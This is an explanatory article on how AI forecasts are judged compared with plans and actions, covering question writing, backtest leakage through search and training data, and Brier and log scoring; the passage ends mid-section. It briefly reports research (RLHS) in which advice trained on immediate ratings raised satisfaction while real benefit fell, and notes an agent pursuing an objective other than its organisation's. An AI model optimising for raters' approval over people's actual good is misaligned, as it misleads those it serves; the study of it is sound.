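# How people judge AI forecasts, and how that differs from judging plans and actions

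## What is being judged: a forecast, a plan or an action

An AI forecast is a statement by an AI system about an event whose outcome nobody knows yet, usually with a probability attached. Most of the systems that make forecasts are large language models, the technology behind chatbots, with tools for searching the web. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes systems that put probabilities on election results, stock-market falls and the Pope's travel plans. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with one of the companies in this field, had written a year earlier that the best models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but by August 2026 thought they were close. Forecasts are unusually easy to check because in most cases the event eventually happens or fails to happen, and anyone can then compare the probability with the result. Advice and actions can seldom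 be checked so directly. The same AI system may now make forecasts, give advice and take actions within an hour.

A manufacturer buys an essential part from one supplier. In January, its AI system reports a 30% chance that the supplier will fail within the year. The system then proposes moving the orders to another firm, cancels the old contract and places the new orders. The 30% is a forecast. The proposal is a plan, a course of action that someone may adopt or reject. Cancelling the contract and placing the orders are actions, steps that the system itself takes in the world.

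People can check the forecast only if "fail" has a definite meaning, since a supplier can miss deliveries for months without going bankrupt. A forecasting question defines it by naming an event, a deadline and a way to find out, as in "Will the supplier file for bankruptcy by 31 December, according to the public register?" The ruling on what happened is called the question's resolution.

The OTexts textbook section *Forecasting, planning and goals* warns that businesses often confuse forecasts with goals, which are what one would like to happen, and with plans, which are responses to forecasts and goals. AI researchers sometimes define a plan more narrowly. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a sequence of actions that reaches the goal when someone carries it out. The everyday sense is better for judging plans, because it includes bad ones.

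### How the three differ

| | Forecast | Plan | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A 30% chance of bankruptcy by 31 December | Move the orders to another firm | The system cancels the contract and reorders |
| What settles the judgement | What happened | Likely results, weighed against those of the alternatives | What the system did, whether it had permission, and what followed |
| When the judgement arrives | At resolution | Mostly before adoption | Partly at once, partly as the consequences appear |
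| Do the judge's values enter? | Not once the question is fixed | Yes | Yes |
| Does anyone see the path not taken? | An ordinary forecast does not require it | No | No |

Values influence the choice to forecast whether a supplier will go bankrupt rather than whether it will deliver late, but they play no part in checking the forecast. Two managers who disagree about loyalty to an old supplier, or about how much risk the firm should bear, will still check the forecast against the same entry in the register.

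Siddiqui and Perera (2026) scored plans and forecasts separately in *RehearsalBench*, an experiment in which ten language models managed simulated bank call centres. Each model chose a plan and then, in a fresh conversation, forecast the effects of a fixed list of changes, such as a cut in staff or the introduction of an AI voice agent. The plan score included the dollar cost that each bank's stakeholders assigned to a repeated or lost call. The forecast score left out these costs and compared the predicted range with the simulated effect. If the stakeholders assigned a different cost to a lost call, the ranking of the plans could change without affecting the forecast scores.

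Skill at forecasting did not guarantee skill at planning, or the reverse. Models from DeepSeek and Alibaba both chose plans worth 5.3% of the cost of changing nothing, but DeepSeek's forecasts were 62% better than a baseline that always predicted no effect, and Alibaba's were 55% better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna forecast about as well as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 (59% better than the baseline, against 62%), yet Luna's plans gained almost nothing, while Haiku's gained between 5% and 7%.

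Forecasts and plans differ just as much in when people have to judge them. The manufacturer can wait until December to score the 30%, but it has to accept or reject the switch in January, when it can judge the plan only by how good it looks, which is weak evidence of how well it will work. Balepur and colleagues had 126 people work through maths and trivia questions with the help of AI-written plans. The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful of two in only 52% of the maths pairs and 56% of the trivia pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Some flaws became apparent only when someone followed the steps, as when a suggested web search led to an irrelevant page. People can judge some aspects of an action quickly, because a log shows whether the system cancelled the contract and whether it had the authority to do so, but it takes longer to judge whether the cancellation was wise.

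The manufacturer may never know whether switching suppliers was the better choice, because it will not see the year it would have had with the old supplier. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The textbook section *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of Joyce, a patient who lives four more years on the standard treatment. With a new operation she would have lived only one more year, but nobody will observe that. The bankruptcy forecast mostly avoids this problem, because the old supplier still exists after the switch and the register will show whether it failed. However, losing a large customer may have contributed to its failure.

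Siddiqui and Perera avoided the problem by testing every plan on the same simulated calls. Their comparison is therefore only as reliable as their simulator, which uses call records from 1999 to 2003 and assumed ranges for values such as the share of calls a voice agent can handle alone.

### The forecasts inside a plan

A plan looks like a different kind of thing from a forecast, but a large part of it consists of forecasts. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, shows how to take it apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act A as a weighted sum over its possible outcomes o:

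EU(A) = Σ P(o, given A) × U(o)

Each P is a conditional forecast, the probability of an outcome if the agent chooses the act. Each U is a number for how good that outcome is, based on what the judge values.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the new firm is certain to deliver and that a bankruptcy at the old one would halt production. The manufacturer values steady supply at today's price at 10, steady supply at the new firm's higher price at 8, and a halt at 0. Staying is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 and switching is worth 8, so it should switch. If the new firm charged more, so that supply from it was worth only 6, the manufacturer should stay, even though the forecast and the order of the outcomes from best to worst would be the same. The judge must therefore say how much better one outcome is than another, as well as rank them. The encyclopedia gives a similar example, in which a walker faces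 a 60% chance of rain. On one set of values, taking an umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it behind is worth 4. On another set that ranks the outcomes in the same order, taking it is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 4.4.

This division helps show what people disagree about. A manager who rejects the switch may think 30% is too high or doubt that the new firm will deliver, and later events can provide evidence about either belief. Another manager may accept every probability but mind the higher price more, and no event will settle that difference. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) uses the word "judgment" only for working out how good or bad each outcome would be, and treats this as a separate skill from prediction. Its example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. The choice is easy if the bank knows whether the payment is fraudulent. If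 it is unsure, it also needs to know what it loses by turning away an honest customer and by letting a fraud through.

Anyone who judges a plan before its results are in is also judging forecasts, often without noticing. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, found that this matters when developers train AI systems on ratings of their advice. A person who rates shopping advice on the spot has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the advice can influence that guess. In their simulated shop, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction while the real benefit to customers fell below zero. When raters saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating the advice, both rose. Another language model did the rating during training, but Liang and colleagues also report better results for this second method in a study with human participants.

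*Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) turns the same division into a checklist for AI agents. It compares an agent's forecasts with what happened, the value of its choices with that of a benchmark policy, and its objective with what the organisation wants. An agent could forecast well and make choices that serve its objective, even if that objective isn't what the organisation wants.

The division is not always clear. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a companion encyclopedia entry on rivals to expected utility, lists challenges to the theory that include goods with no common measure and probabilities nobody can state precisely. If leaving the old supplier would eliminate most of a small town's jobs, the manufacturer may be unable to justify any number for U.

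### Four questions about a forecast

Even a forecast on its own can be good in one way and bad in another. The meteorologist Murphy (1993) distinguished three kinds of goodness in *What is a good forecast?*, and a fourth is worth adding because many AI forecasts come with written reasoning.

A judge may ask whether the forecast was accurate. Murphy called the match between forecasts and observations "quality", and scoring formulas measure it once outcomes are known.

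A separate question is whether the forecast matched the forecaster's real belief, which Murphy called consistency. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, examined 590 temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City but had to leave out consistency because they had no access to the forecasters' private judgments. They note that consistency is the only kind of goodness entirely within the forecaster's control, and that other people can hardly verify it. One workable definition of an AI system's "belief" is the probability that fits the rest of its behaviour. If the system reports a 30% chance of bankruptcy but orders emergency stock as though the chance were 50%, the reported number is probably not the one it acts on.

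This section adds the soundness of the reasoning to Murphy's list. The system may have arrived at 30% by reading news about a different company with a similar name, and the forecast could still score well in December. If the rationale (the written reasoning behind the forecast) reflects how the system reached its number, someone who reads it can catch the mistake in January and has good reason to distrust the next forecast too.

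A forecast can also be judged by its usefulness, which Murphy calls value, meaning what people gain by having the forecast when they decide. With the manufacturer's original values (10, 8 and 0), switching is better whenever the chance of bankruptcy exceeds 20%. A more accurate forecast of 40% instead of 30% would not change the decision, but a correction from 18% to 22% would reverse it. Brooks and Doswell compare a forecaster who is one degree out on ten days with another who is exactly right on nine days and ten degrees out on the tenth. Their average errors are equal, but most users would probably get more from the forecaster with ten small misses. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) applies this idea to language models and compares their predictions by how useful they are for decisions, while the usual benchmarks measure only accuracy. De Neufville complains that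 decision makers hardly know what to do with a single probability unless they also learn why the event is likely and what would make it more or less so.

### How little one outcome shows

Suppose the supplier is still in business in December. That is only weak evidence that the manufacturer's system gave the right probability, even though it rated survival more likely than not. Suppose a rival system had given a 40% chance of bankruptcy, where the manufacturer's system gave 30%. The manufacturer's system then gave 70% to what happened, and the rival gave 60%. Under Bayes' rule, the supplier's survival multiplies the odds in favour of the manufacturer's system by 0.70 / 0.60, or about 1.17. A manager who thought the two systems equally likely to have the right probability should now favour the manufacturer's system by 54 to 46. If the supplier had gone bankrupt, the factor would have been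 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, and the manager should have favoured the rival by 57 to 43.

More cases help, but slowly. If ten unrelated suppliers each receive the same pair of forecasts and seven survive, the factors multiply to 1.24 in favour of the system that said 70%. If six survive, they multiply to 0.80, so one more bankruptcy is enough to favour the other system. If 70% is the right figure, the odds in its favour typically reach 20 to 1 only after about 140 suppliers.

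For this reason, forecasters should be judged on sets of forecasts rather than single ones. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* reports that even with 100 questions and a fairly large gap in skill, the difference would reach statistical significance less than half the time. Real questions provide less evidence than ideal ones because their outcomes can share a cause. One recession can bankrupt forty suppliers, and those forty bankruptcies carry much less information about a forecaster than forty unrelated ones. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise organisers with enough resources to start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. The summer 2026 tournament for AI forecasters in *FutureEval* (2026), a benchmark run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, had 300 to 500 questions.

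There are rarely as many plans to judge as forecasts. A manufacturer may change its main supplier once in a decade, and the result of that change is evidence as weak as the result of a single forecast.

### Where the contrast weakens

Some plans can be checked right away. Siddiqui and Perera mention SWE-bench, a benchmark in which a model edits a program to fix a reported fault and the project's own tests determine whether it succeeded. Similarly, a program can check every step of a formal mathematical proof. The judge then hardly needs to forecast anything, as long as the check covers what people care about, which it may not. When Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts at following unhelpful plans, they found that most failed because the person or AI agent carried out correct steps badly.

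Some forecasts are never clearly judged right or wrong. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, built a system that wrote 1,499 forecasting questions and resolved them months later. They estimate that about 96% of the questions were verifiable and unambiguous and that about 95% of the resolutions were correct. Those rates are good, but they still imply about sixty defective questions and some wrong resolutions. Other questions take too long to resolve to be much help. Atanasov and Himmelstein note that a tournament may include some that stay open for many years.

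Conditional forecasts are harder to judge. They matter most to a plan, but they are the least likely to be checked because their conditions may never be met. If the manufacturer keeps its old supplier, no one can check the forecast of how well the new one would have delivered. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (2026) raises this point about systems that predict how people will respond to them. It notes that a system with a fixed way of acting can test its forecasts for the moves it makes, but cannot compare those moves with ones it never makes.

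## Setting the questions and keeping the answers hidden

A fair test needs a question that events can settle and a forecaster that cannot look up the answer. The bankruptcy question is easy to settle because a public register records the answer, but managers usually start with something vaguer, such as "Will this supplier let us down next year?" Keeping the answer hidden is harder than setting a clear question, because researchers often test AI systems on events that have already happened.

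### Writing a question that events can settle

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test they credit to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. Under this test, a question needs more work if even a clairvoyant couldn't say whether the answer was yes or no. "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" fails, because countries now rarely declare war and may call the fighting a "police action". The usual fix is to replace one vague question with several narrow ones. For "Will the US decline as a world power?", the guidelines suggest asking whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050, along with similar questions about the dollar and the national debt.

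The manager's question can likewise become separate questions about bankruptcy, faulty parts and late deliveries. The one about late deliveries might read:

> Will more than 10% of the supplier's deliveries due between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2027 arrive over five working days late, according to the warehouse's goods-received log?
>
> A delivery's due date is the one on the order when the supplier accepted it. A delivery arrives when its last item does. Orders that the manufacturer cancels or postpones do not count. If the supplier stops trading, all its outstanding orders count as late. If the log is incomplete, the finance department uses the carriers' receipts for the missing entries. If fewer than 20 deliveries fall due, the department voids the question. Otherwise it settles the question on January 15, 2028.

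The first sentence names the event, the deadline and the source. Nearly all the rest covers edge cases that will probably never come up. Annulling a question means cancelling it, so that nobody's forecast counts. The settlement date is two weeks after the deadline because a delivery due on December 31 doesn't count as late until five more working days have passed. The finance department settles the question because the buyers who chose the supplier may prefer one answer.

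The writer also has to decide whether the question is about the source or about the world. Metaculus gives its moderators a checklist with an example of each. A question about when the World Health Organization will announce the end of a pandemic is about the organisation's behaviour, while a question about whether 2021 will be the hottest year "according to NASA" is about the temperature, and NASA is just a convenient source. Questions about the world need a fallback in case the named source fails. Metaculus also warns moderators against questions that depend on somebody saying particular words, such as when a losing candidate will "concede", because people under pressure to say something often say it vaguely.

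Some ambiguity remains even in carefully written questions. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a dispute over what "regularly sell" and "restaurant" meant in one question, which an arbiter had to settle.

A clear question can still be useless as a test of skill. Bosse and colleagues give the example of rolling a fair die, and add that nobody should expect a forecaster to beat an efficient market on whether a share price will pass some level. They also wanted to avoid questions with nearly certain answers and sets of questions that all depended on the same few events. Their system drafted 14,073 questions and kept 1,499, after AI checkers rejected every draft they did not rate "great" for both quality and clarity.

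### Annulled questions and wrong answers

In the spring 2026 round of FutureEval, Metaculus asked AI forecasters 327 questions and annulled 30 (9%) of them. The answer was No for 67% of the yes-or-no questions, which is normal. The share was 80% in Metaculus's tournament for the second quarter of 2025, about 70% on its main site, and 71% among the questions of Bosse and colleagues.

Forecasting questions tend to be about whether something will change by a deadline, and most things don't change that fast. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution would act on an announced plan within three months almost always resolved No. A forecaster who knows nothing about the subjects can therefore do fairly well by leaning towards No on every question. Metaculus's prompt for its AI forecasters already includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the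 status quo.

Questions are usually annulled because their sources fail to provide the data needed to resolve them. When an expert checked 100 of the questions from Bosse and colleagues by hand, three needed to be annulled. For one, a US government shutdown had stopped data collection, and for the other two, the named sources did not publish the required figures. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions.

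An annulment rule can also bias a test. Suppose the supplier is late so often in January and February that the manufacturer moves its orders elsewhere in March. Fewer than 20 deliveries then fall due, so the finance department annuls a question whose answer was likely to be yes. Across many suppliers, the remaining questions would make deliveries look more punctual than they were. A better rule would answer the question using the deliveries that fell due before the move, however few.

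Wrong resolutions are harder to notice than annulments. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites an error rate of 1 to 5% from an earlier study that used Perplexity, an AI search service, to resolve the questions. Even a rate this low can distort some scores, as the next section explains. The errors are also likely to cluster in questions where the right answer is that nothing happened. A US attack on Greenland would have been widely reported, so finding no news of one is good evidence that it didn't happen. But finding no news proves very little for a question like one from Bosse and colleagues, which asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. Their main AI resolver got that answer wrong.

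Resolving a question carefully by hand took 13 minutes, even with AI help. At that rate, all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours, so organisers have good reason to automate the work and check a random sample by hand. The choice of AI model matters too. One question was whether a government web page would list certain grants between October and December. Google's Gemini 3 Pro checked a later version of the page, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 either found archived copies from the right months or recognised that it could not verify the answer.

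### Live questions and backtests

Questions about events that have not happened yet make the cleanest test, because no search engine can reveal the outcomes. In FutureEval's spring round, each question stayed open to the AI forecasters for an hour and a half, and Metaculus hid the professional forecasters' answers so that nobody could copy them. But results arrive slowly, since the round opened in January and some of its questions resolved in May. A developer who wants to compare ten versions of a system cannot wait five months for each comparison.

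A backtest avoids the wait for events to happen. The tester picks an earlier date, gives the system only the information available then, and asks about events whose outcomes are now known, so the tester can score the forecasts the same day. But information about the outcome can still reach the system in several ways and inflate its score, a problem known as leakage.

One compromise is to save the evidence while the questions are still open. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents research their questions in October 2025 and stored the results. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro near the end of the year, they gave it the stored research and told it that the date was still October. This keeps answers from leaking through searches, but it would not help if the model's training data ran past October.

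Paleka and colleagues point out that backtesting is also becoming less practical for the newest models. A clean backtest needs questions that resolved after the model's training data ended. Developers now release models sooner after that date and replace them faster, so there are fewer such questions, and they cover shorter periods.

### Questions that could only have one answer by now

Suppose that in 2021 someone asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. The question resolved No, so a tester in 2025 might include it in a backtest. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so by 2025 the question could only have resolved No. A forecaster that can tell when the test is taking place can deduce the answer without knowing anything about her health. Paleka and colleagues, who give this example, call the problem logical leakage.

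Some published datasets contain questions whose answers can be inferred from the date by which they resolved. Halawi and colleagues (2024) collected questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including one on whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. That question could have resolved by January 2024 only if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in the dataset had this flaw, as did at least 10% of those in a dataset by Tao and colleagues (2025), whose questions had all resolved by August 2024.

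The effect on an average score is modest. Forecasts are usually measured by the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster that always says 50% scores 0.25. If that forecaster spotted every flawed question and answered it perfectly, but still said 50% on the rest, its average would improve by about 0.01 on the first dataset and 0.025 on the second. That could still change the ranking of forecasters whose scores are close.

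Questions written after the event can leak much more. Dai and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn news articles into questions that someone could supposedly have asked before the news broke. News reports mostly describe things that happened, so the questions did too. One asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask this in October without already knowing about the body. Paleka and colleagues judge that over 90% of the dataset consists of such overly specific questions, though they admit this is subjective.

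To measure how much the wording alone gives away the answers, they trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on part of the data and tested it on later questions without giving it any documents. They report accuracies above 80% on the yes-or-no questions, but their appendix instead gives up to 80% on the questions with four options, where guessing would get 25%. Either figure is far too high for a model with no information about the events. On ordinary questions from Metaculus and the play-money prediction market Manifold, the same method reached only 55% and 59%, respectively.

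Generating questions from news archives also leaves some questions out. If a company closes early in 2025, journalists stop writing about it, so a system that generates questions from the news will never produce one about the company's revenue that autumn. A forecaster in 2024 might well have been asked that question, and the right answer would have been zero.

A tester can remove logical leakage by keeping only questions whose every possible answer could have been verified by the test date. The bias in news-based questions is harder to remove. Some researchers add altered copies of each question that resolve the other way, but Paleka and colleagues still found the resulting questions too specific.

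### Searches that reach past the date

Most AI forecasters search the web, so a backtest has to hide everything published after the chosen date. Testers commonly rely on the search engine's date filter. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, and limited the results to January to September 2024. One result was dated January 2024 but mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced that October.

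El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often this happens. They searched for 393 resolved Metaculus questions with the date filter set to the day each question opened, then had a language model check about 100 pages per question for information from after that day. For 71% of questions, Google returned at least one page with a strong hint about the outcome, and for 41% it returned at least one that directly revealed the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%.

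The information gets in by several routes. A database of missile tests first published in 2017 had entries up to 2023. The text of a 2016 article contained no later information, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. One page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but reported that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, so checking the dates on pages would not have caught it. A page can also reveal an answer by what it leaves out. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that runs to 2025 and lists no war shows that there was no war by 2024.

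El Lahib and colleagues then tested how much the leaks helped a forecaster, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on 93 questions from 2025. With only clean pages, the model's Brier score was 0.24, hardly better than answering 50% every time and no better than its score without any pages. With only the pages that gave strong hints or the answer, it scored 0.11. This gap is probably larger than the inflation in a typical backtest, because all 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, and the model was given the leaking pages on their own, whereas a normal search would mix them with dozens of clean ones.

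Deleting pages that leak the answer can also bias a backtest. Paleka and colleagues note that an earlier version of a deleted page may have pointed towards the wrong outcome. A real forecaster at the time would have read that version and might have believed it, but the forecaster in the backtest never sees it and so can't be misled by it.

Search rankings can reveal later events even when every page returned predates them, because the search engine ranks old pages using what people have come to care about since. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, articles on American politics ranked high, although the date meant little in politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology.

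Both papers recommend stored copies of the web from the right period, though El Lahib and colleagues did not test how well they work. Stored copies keep later information out of the pages, but the ranking still leaks it if a current search engine ranks the copies. Ranking them by simple word matching or with an older model would avoid this but would give worse search results.

### Training data that runs past the stated date

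An AI forecaster without a search tool may still have been trained on text that reveals the outcome. To avoid this, testers use questions that resolved after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data is supposed to end. Developers usually publish this date, but they do so to tell users when the model's knowledge becomes unreliable, not to guarantee that the data contains nothing later. Data from later stages of training, such as users' ratings of answers, may be more recent.

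The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had a stated cutoff of October 2023, answered that it had no record of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in 2023. When Paleka and colleagues added an instruction that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. This may have been a good guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a November visit. Standing instructions can also reveal events after a model's cutoff. Those for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

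The release date is a safer limit than the stated cutoff, because a model cannot have trained on events that came after its release. Waiting a few months past the cutoff is a weaker safeguard but leaves more questions to use. Further training on past forecasting questions can leak outcomes in a different way, which the section on training feedback covers.

### Why scores before and after the cutoff prove little

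*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that a popular check for memorised answers does not work. In this check, a tester compares the model's scores on questions that resolved before the cutoff with its scores on later ones, and takes much better scores on the earlier questions as evidence that the model memorised their outcomes.

If a model's training data ends in December 2025, it includes a lot about the autumn of 2025. This information can legitimately help the model forecast January 2026, but it is stale by October 2026. The model's scores would therefore get worse with time even if its training data contained none of the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie call this effect recency. Recency and leakage both depend on the training cutoff, and both make scores on earlier questions look better.

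To show that recency alone can trigger the standard leakage check, they tested five leading models on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the outcomes should have been in the training data. They split each model's questions at the middle date and compared its Brier score with the human crowd's in each half. Relative to the crowd, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 all did significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061. The check would have flagged all four for leakage.

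The exception was MiniMax-M3, with a gap of only 0.017. It had the latest cutoff, so its questions covered only March to July 2026. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to those months, every gap became statistically indistinguishable from zero, with GPT-5.5's falling from 0.061 to 0.008. The original gaps had mostly reflected the length of the period each model's questions covered. This result also addresses the worry that 30 days is a short margin when stated cutoffs are unreliable. If one model's training data had run well past its stated cutoff, its gap should not have shrunk along with the others.

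The check can also fail in the other direction. A model that would otherwise score worse on the older questions might have memorised some of their outcomes. The two effects could cancel, so equal scores on both sides of the cutoff do not show that a backtest is free of memorised answers.

More questions would not help, as a short argument shows. Let m be the model's average Brier score on questions from before the cutoff, and m₀ the score it would have earned there from legitimate information alone. The inflation is

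B = m₀ − m

The backtest measures m but not m₀. The two are equal after the cutoff, because nothing can leak, but the scores don't determine m₀ before it. We know only that m₀ lies between m and 1, the worst possible Brier score. If m is 0.10, the inflation could be anything from 0 to 0.90.

A value of 0.90 isn't believable. But if the model's honest forecasts were at least as good as saying 50% every time, m₀ would be at most 0.25, and the inflation could still be as high as 0.15. That is over three times the gap between the best and worst models that Bosse and colleagues compared, which scored 0.134 and 0.179.

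### What a partial memory is worth

A model need not remember an outcome clearly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information pulls the forecast part of the way from its honest value towards the outcome. Let w be the fraction of the distance, from 0 for no leakage to 1 for full memorisation. The remaining error is then (1 − w) times the honest error. Since the Brier score squares the error, an honest score of b falls to (1 − w)²b, and the inflation is the difference:

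b − (1 − w)²b = b(2w − w²)

Suppose a backtest asks whether a certain supplier would go bankrupt in 2024, and it did. Using only legitimate information, the model would have forecast 0.30, for a Brier score of (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49. A vague memory of the bankruptcy moves the forecast halfway to the correct answer, to 0.65, which lowers the score by 0.3675 to (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225. Perfect memory would have lowered it by 0.49, to 0, so the vague memory gives 75% of the full improvement.

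| Pull towards the answer (w) | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.2401 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.1225 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

The gain also depends on how surprising the outcome was. If the honest forecast had been 0.90, b would be only 0.01, and the same halfway pull would gain 0.0075, about a fiftieth as much. Leakage therefore helps most on questions the model would otherwise have got badly wrong. These questions also best separate good forecasters from poor ones. A tester learns little from the percentage of questions that leaked without also knowing which ones did.

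To test the formula, Zhang and Stadie planted leaks. They trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B, on the same large body of text, which included news-style documents about past forecasting questions. The only difference was that these documents stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other, so both copies gained the same legitimate knowledge. They randomly varied the number of documents per question from none to 64.

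With no documents, the two copies scored almost the same. One document per question improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. The gain from 64 documents was about thirteen times as large on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest fifth. The formula predicted the gains within the margin of error in seven of ten groups of questions, but it overstated them on the hardest questions, where the model made less use of the documents. The formula also assumes that leaked information always points towards the truth, but a model that has partly memorized a false report could do worse.

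### Three outside references

A tester cannot detect the inflation from the scores alone, so they need a reference from outside the backtest. Zhang and Stadie propose three, two of which can measure leakage.

A reliably known cutoff makes it possible to test for leakage. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as questions move further from the cutoff, whereas memorised outcomes should stop abruptly there, so a sudden worsening of the scores at that date is a sign of leakage. This method, called regression discontinuity, measures leakage only close to the cutoff. Extending the result to older questions requires an assumption about how the scores would have changed without leakage. In the experiment with planted leaks, the method found a jump of 0.052 at the right date, compared with 0.012 for the clean copy, but the leaks had actually improved the scores by an average of 0.024. Part of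 the difference arose because 83% of the planted outcomes were No, which taught the model to lean towards No. This hurt its forecasts after the cutoff, where Yes was more common.

Another reference is a clean model, whose earlier cutoff means it cannot have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the suspect model's Brier score worsens from 0.10 before its cutoff to 0.18 after it, while the clean model's worsens from 0.15 to 0.20 on similar questions. The clean model's change of 0.05 estimates the effect of recency. The suspect model's change is 0.08, which leaves 0.03 for leakage, so its corrected score on the earlier questions is 0.13. The two models need not be equally good, but without leakage their scores must change by the same amount over time. An old, weak model is a poor control because it benefits less from recent knowledge, so too much of the suspect model's change is attributed to leakage.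 When Zhang and Stadie used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the control for a much newer model, the leakage estimate rose to 0.055. With a better-matched control, they found no significant leakage.

The last method is to ask the model the same question in several wordings, average its answers and look for a pattern in its errors. A partial leak moves the forecast only part of the way towards the outcome, so high forecasts tend to be too low and low forecasts too high. A well-calibrated forecaster without leaked information, whose 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time, would not show this pattern. The method can only detect leakage, and it misses complete memorisation, which leaves no error to examine. Overconfidence also hides the pattern, and the correction for it proved too unstable to trust on leading models.

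Zhang and Stadie applied the first two methods to current models. They compared DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 with models that have later cutoffs, which should show no jump at the dates tested, and found no significant jump at any model's own cutoff. A second comparison, with forecasts that two earlier OpenAI models had made before the outcomes existed, found a significant jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5. This is decent evidence of some leakage near the cutoff, but the comparison included only 60 questions from before that date, and similar comparisons at dates without a cutoff produced jumps of up to 0.048.

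The negative results are weaker than they look because the first comparison could reliably detect only jumps of about 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model. It could easily have missed a smaller leak, which could still have changed the order of two close competitors.

### A checklist for backtests

A tester who can wait should use live questions, which avoid most of these problems. The evidence above suggests these checks for anyone who has to judge a backtest.

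| Check | Accept | Reject or correct |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | Someone could have verified every possible answer by the date of the test | Some questions could have resolved only one way by then |
| Origin of the questions | People or systems wrote them before the outcomes | A system wrote them from later news, and a weak model without documents beats guessing by a wide margin |
| Resolutions | A person checked a random sample, and the report gives the numbers of errors and annulments | An AI search settled everything and nobody checked |
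| Search | The forecaster saw only stored pages from the right period | It used a live search engine with a date filter |
| Ranking | A method without later knowledge chose the pages | A current search engine chose them, and the report ignores the possible bias |
| Training data | All questions resolved after the model's release, or at least several months after its stated cutoff | Questions resolved before or just after the cutoff, and the report gives no estimate of leakage |
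| Evidence about leakage | A jump test at a known cutoff or a well-matched clean model, with a margin of error | Only a comparison of scores before and after the cutoff, whatever it found |
| Size of the claim | The lead over rivals is larger than any leak the tests could have missed | The lead is 0.02 and the tests could have missed a leak of 0.05 |

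## Scoring forecasts once the outcomes are known

Suppose the manufacturer tests three AI systems on ten deliveries, five of which arrive late. Each system forecasts the chance that each delivery will be late. System A gives five deliveries an 80% chance, and four of those are late. It gives the other five a 20% chance, and one of those is late. System B gives every delivery a 50% chance. System C is more confident than A, giving 95% where A gives 80% and 5% where A gives 20%.

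B clearly did worst. A and C favoured the same outcome for every delivery and were both wrong about two, so which of them did better depends on how heavily a confident mistake should count.

### The Brier score and the log score

When A forecasts an 80% chance of a late delivery and the delivery is late, its Brier score is the squared gap (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the delivery is on time, the score is 0.64. The 20% forecasts work the same way, so A has eight scores of 0.04 and two of 0.64, which average 0.16.

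The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a forecast that was certain and right, and negative for any other, so higher is better. A gave 0.8 to what happened eight times and 0.2 twice, so its mean log score is (8 × ln 0.8 + 2 × ln 0.2) / 10 = −0.500.

| System | Mean Brier score (lower is better) | Mean log score (higher is better) | Favoured outcome happened |
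|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | −0.500 | 80% |
| B | 0.25 | −0.693 | 50% |
| C | 0.1825 | −0.640 | 80% |

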